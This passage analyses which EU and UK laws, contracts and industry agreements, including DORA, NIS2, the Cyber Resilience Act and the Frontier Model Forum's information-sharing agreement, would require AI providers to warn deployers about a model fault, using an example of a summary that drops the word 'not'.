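A company that builds on a model can also complain to the European Commission if it thinks the provider has broken these rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the form. The company has to identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give its reasons. A hospital that only uses a finished product would probably not qualify. A complaint might eventually lead to a penalty for a provider that withheld documents, but it is not a way to get an urgent warning.

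#### Security laws

Several EU laws do require suppliers to warn their customers, but mainly about security or loss of service:

- Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company that handles personal data for another must tell it about a data breach without undue delay. A model provider or host often has this role.
- The NIS2 Directive requires cloud companies and other important services to tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents that are likely to affect the service.
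- Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must tell affected users about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of these duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers some products that contain AI models. It treats a program that includes a model like any other software product. If the model runs on a remote server, the server counts as part of the product only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. OpenAI's servers are therefore probably part of its own ChatGPT app, but not of an insurer's app that sends requests to them. The insurer's users would then depend on the insurer to pass on any warning.

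NIS2 defines an incident to include damage to the integrity of processed data, so a lawyer might argue that the law also covers a missing "not". That reading would stretch a cybersecurity law, and providers should not be expected to warn their customers on that basis.

#### Rules for suppliers to finance

Many banks and insurers depend on a few cloud companies, so financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to report major technology incidents to their regulators. Under DORA, when a supplier supports a critical function, its contract must require it to tell the financial company about anything that could seriously affect the service.

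DORA also lets European authorities directly supervise the most important suppliers by requesting information, inspecting them and recommending changes. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. So the authorities can supervise some of the companies that host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but not the developers themselves.

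Under UK rules that took effect in January 2025, a supplier that the Treasury has designated as critical must report serious incidents to regulators and to the financial firms affected. This is the closest existing model for a duty on AI providers, because the customer does not have to discover the fault first. But the rules cover only designated suppliers, serious incidents and the financial sector. If similar rules covered the provider in the missing-"not" case, it might have to warn the insurer but not the clinic or the law firm.

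#### Promises in contracts and policies

Providers' commitments are most precise about planned changes. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft promised the same for fully released OpenAI models on Azure, and Amazon promised six months' notice for models on Bedrock. A deployer that uses a model through a cloud host has to check the host's policy too.

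Contracts for hosted services may also guarantee a level of uptime and give customers credit when the service falls short. A guarantee of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Uptime is usually calculated from failed requests, so these guarantees would not cover a response that is missing the word "not".

None of these promises obliges a provider to warn deployers that a working model has started giving harmful answers. OpenAI came closest after the GPT-4o incident, when it said publicly that it planned to announce even subtle updates, but it did not take on a contractual duty to customers.

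A large deployer could negotiate a better clause, such as one requiring the provider to give notice within 24 hours of confirming a fault and to list the affected snapshot, dates, hosts and kinds of request. A small clinic has little bargaining power and may not have a contract with the provider. Even with a good clause, if each company in the chain has its own 24 hours, a warning that passes from the provider to a host, then a gateway, then the deployer can take three days to arrive. The model in the example would produce about 3,400 faulty summaries in that time.

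### From provider to provider

None of the rules above requires a provider to warn competitors whose models may share a flaw. The main arrangement between providers is voluntary. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share safety information. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is ongoing and usually voluntary, and it helps companies prepare for future risks. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it.

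The agreement covers sharing, and only three kinds of information qualify:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement probably doesn't cover an ordinary error in summaries, such as the missing "not". Its first category includes weaknesses that affect a model's "intended functionality", which could be read to include such an error. But *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes the focus as risks to public safety and security, and all the Forum's examples involve attacks. The Forum says it kept the agreement narrow so that the right technical teams would receive information they could use.

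Ordinary deployers are not part of the agreement. Amazon and Microsoft are members and also host other companies' models, so a warning can reach two major hosts. However, the agreement lets recipients use a warning for only nine purposes, which include improving safeguards and preparing incident response plans but not alerting customers. The Forum wants to add other frontier AI companies and explore sharing with governments, but does not mention opening the agreement to companies that build on the models.

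The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at its members. It gives no examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether any warning prevented or shortened an incident.

### Narrow definitions or early warnings

The Forum wants laws to define reportable incidents precisely. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would make reports hard to compare because companies would report different things. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company has already found the root cause. It thinks companies should share information about milder problems voluntarily. The Forum's members have an interest in limiting mandatory reports because they would have to file them, but authorities do miss important reports when they receive more than they can read.

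The missing "not" is a difficult case for that position. Suppose one faulty summary in 10,000 puts somebody in hospital. The clinic produces 1.2 faulty summaries a week, so it would expect one such case in about 160 years. The 4,000 deployers together produce 8,000 a week, so they would expect about three cases in four weeks, probably at three different organisations and possibly in three countries. Under a rule based on serious harm, almost every deployer would therefore have nothing to report, and the few reports that arrived would look unrelated.

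Voluntary sharing does not fill this gap, because the clinic has no access to the Forum's channel and Forum members do not share information about this kind of error.

The Forum's concern about deadlines is easier to address. A company can warn people that a model is failing before it knows why. In the invented timetable, the provider confirms the missing "not" in 40 minutes but needs weeks to find and repair the cause. Existing rules already leave time to find the cause after the first warning. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and NIS2 requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later.

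Early warnings can also waste staff time, because some will be wrong. Suppose a provider warns all 4,000 deployers a week before it can confirm a suspected fault, each deployer spends two hours checking, and only one warning in five is correct. On average, each warning lets deployers stop or catch 1,600 faulty summaries, a fifth of the 8,000 produced in a week, but wastes 6,400 hours of staff time, or four hours for each faulty summary stopped or caught. A hospital might gladly accept that tradeoff for its medication notes, while a company that summarises restaurant reviews would not. After several false alarms, both might stop reading the warnings.

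A provider could therefore warn customers of an unconfirmed fault only when errors in their products could injure someone, and warn the others once a second test confirms the fault. Both warnings would reach only the customers the provider can identify.

Instead of waiting for serious harm, the law could require notice when a provider confirms that its own change introduced a fault and that many deployers used the affected version. A provider can establish both facts from its own tests and records, without any report of injury. The Forum's argument for precision applies here too, because almost every update makes a model slightly worse at something. A workable rule would have to specify which faults count. For example, it could cover faults that reverse the meaning of a text, as the missing "not" does, or change a number in it, but exclude a slightly clumsier writing style.
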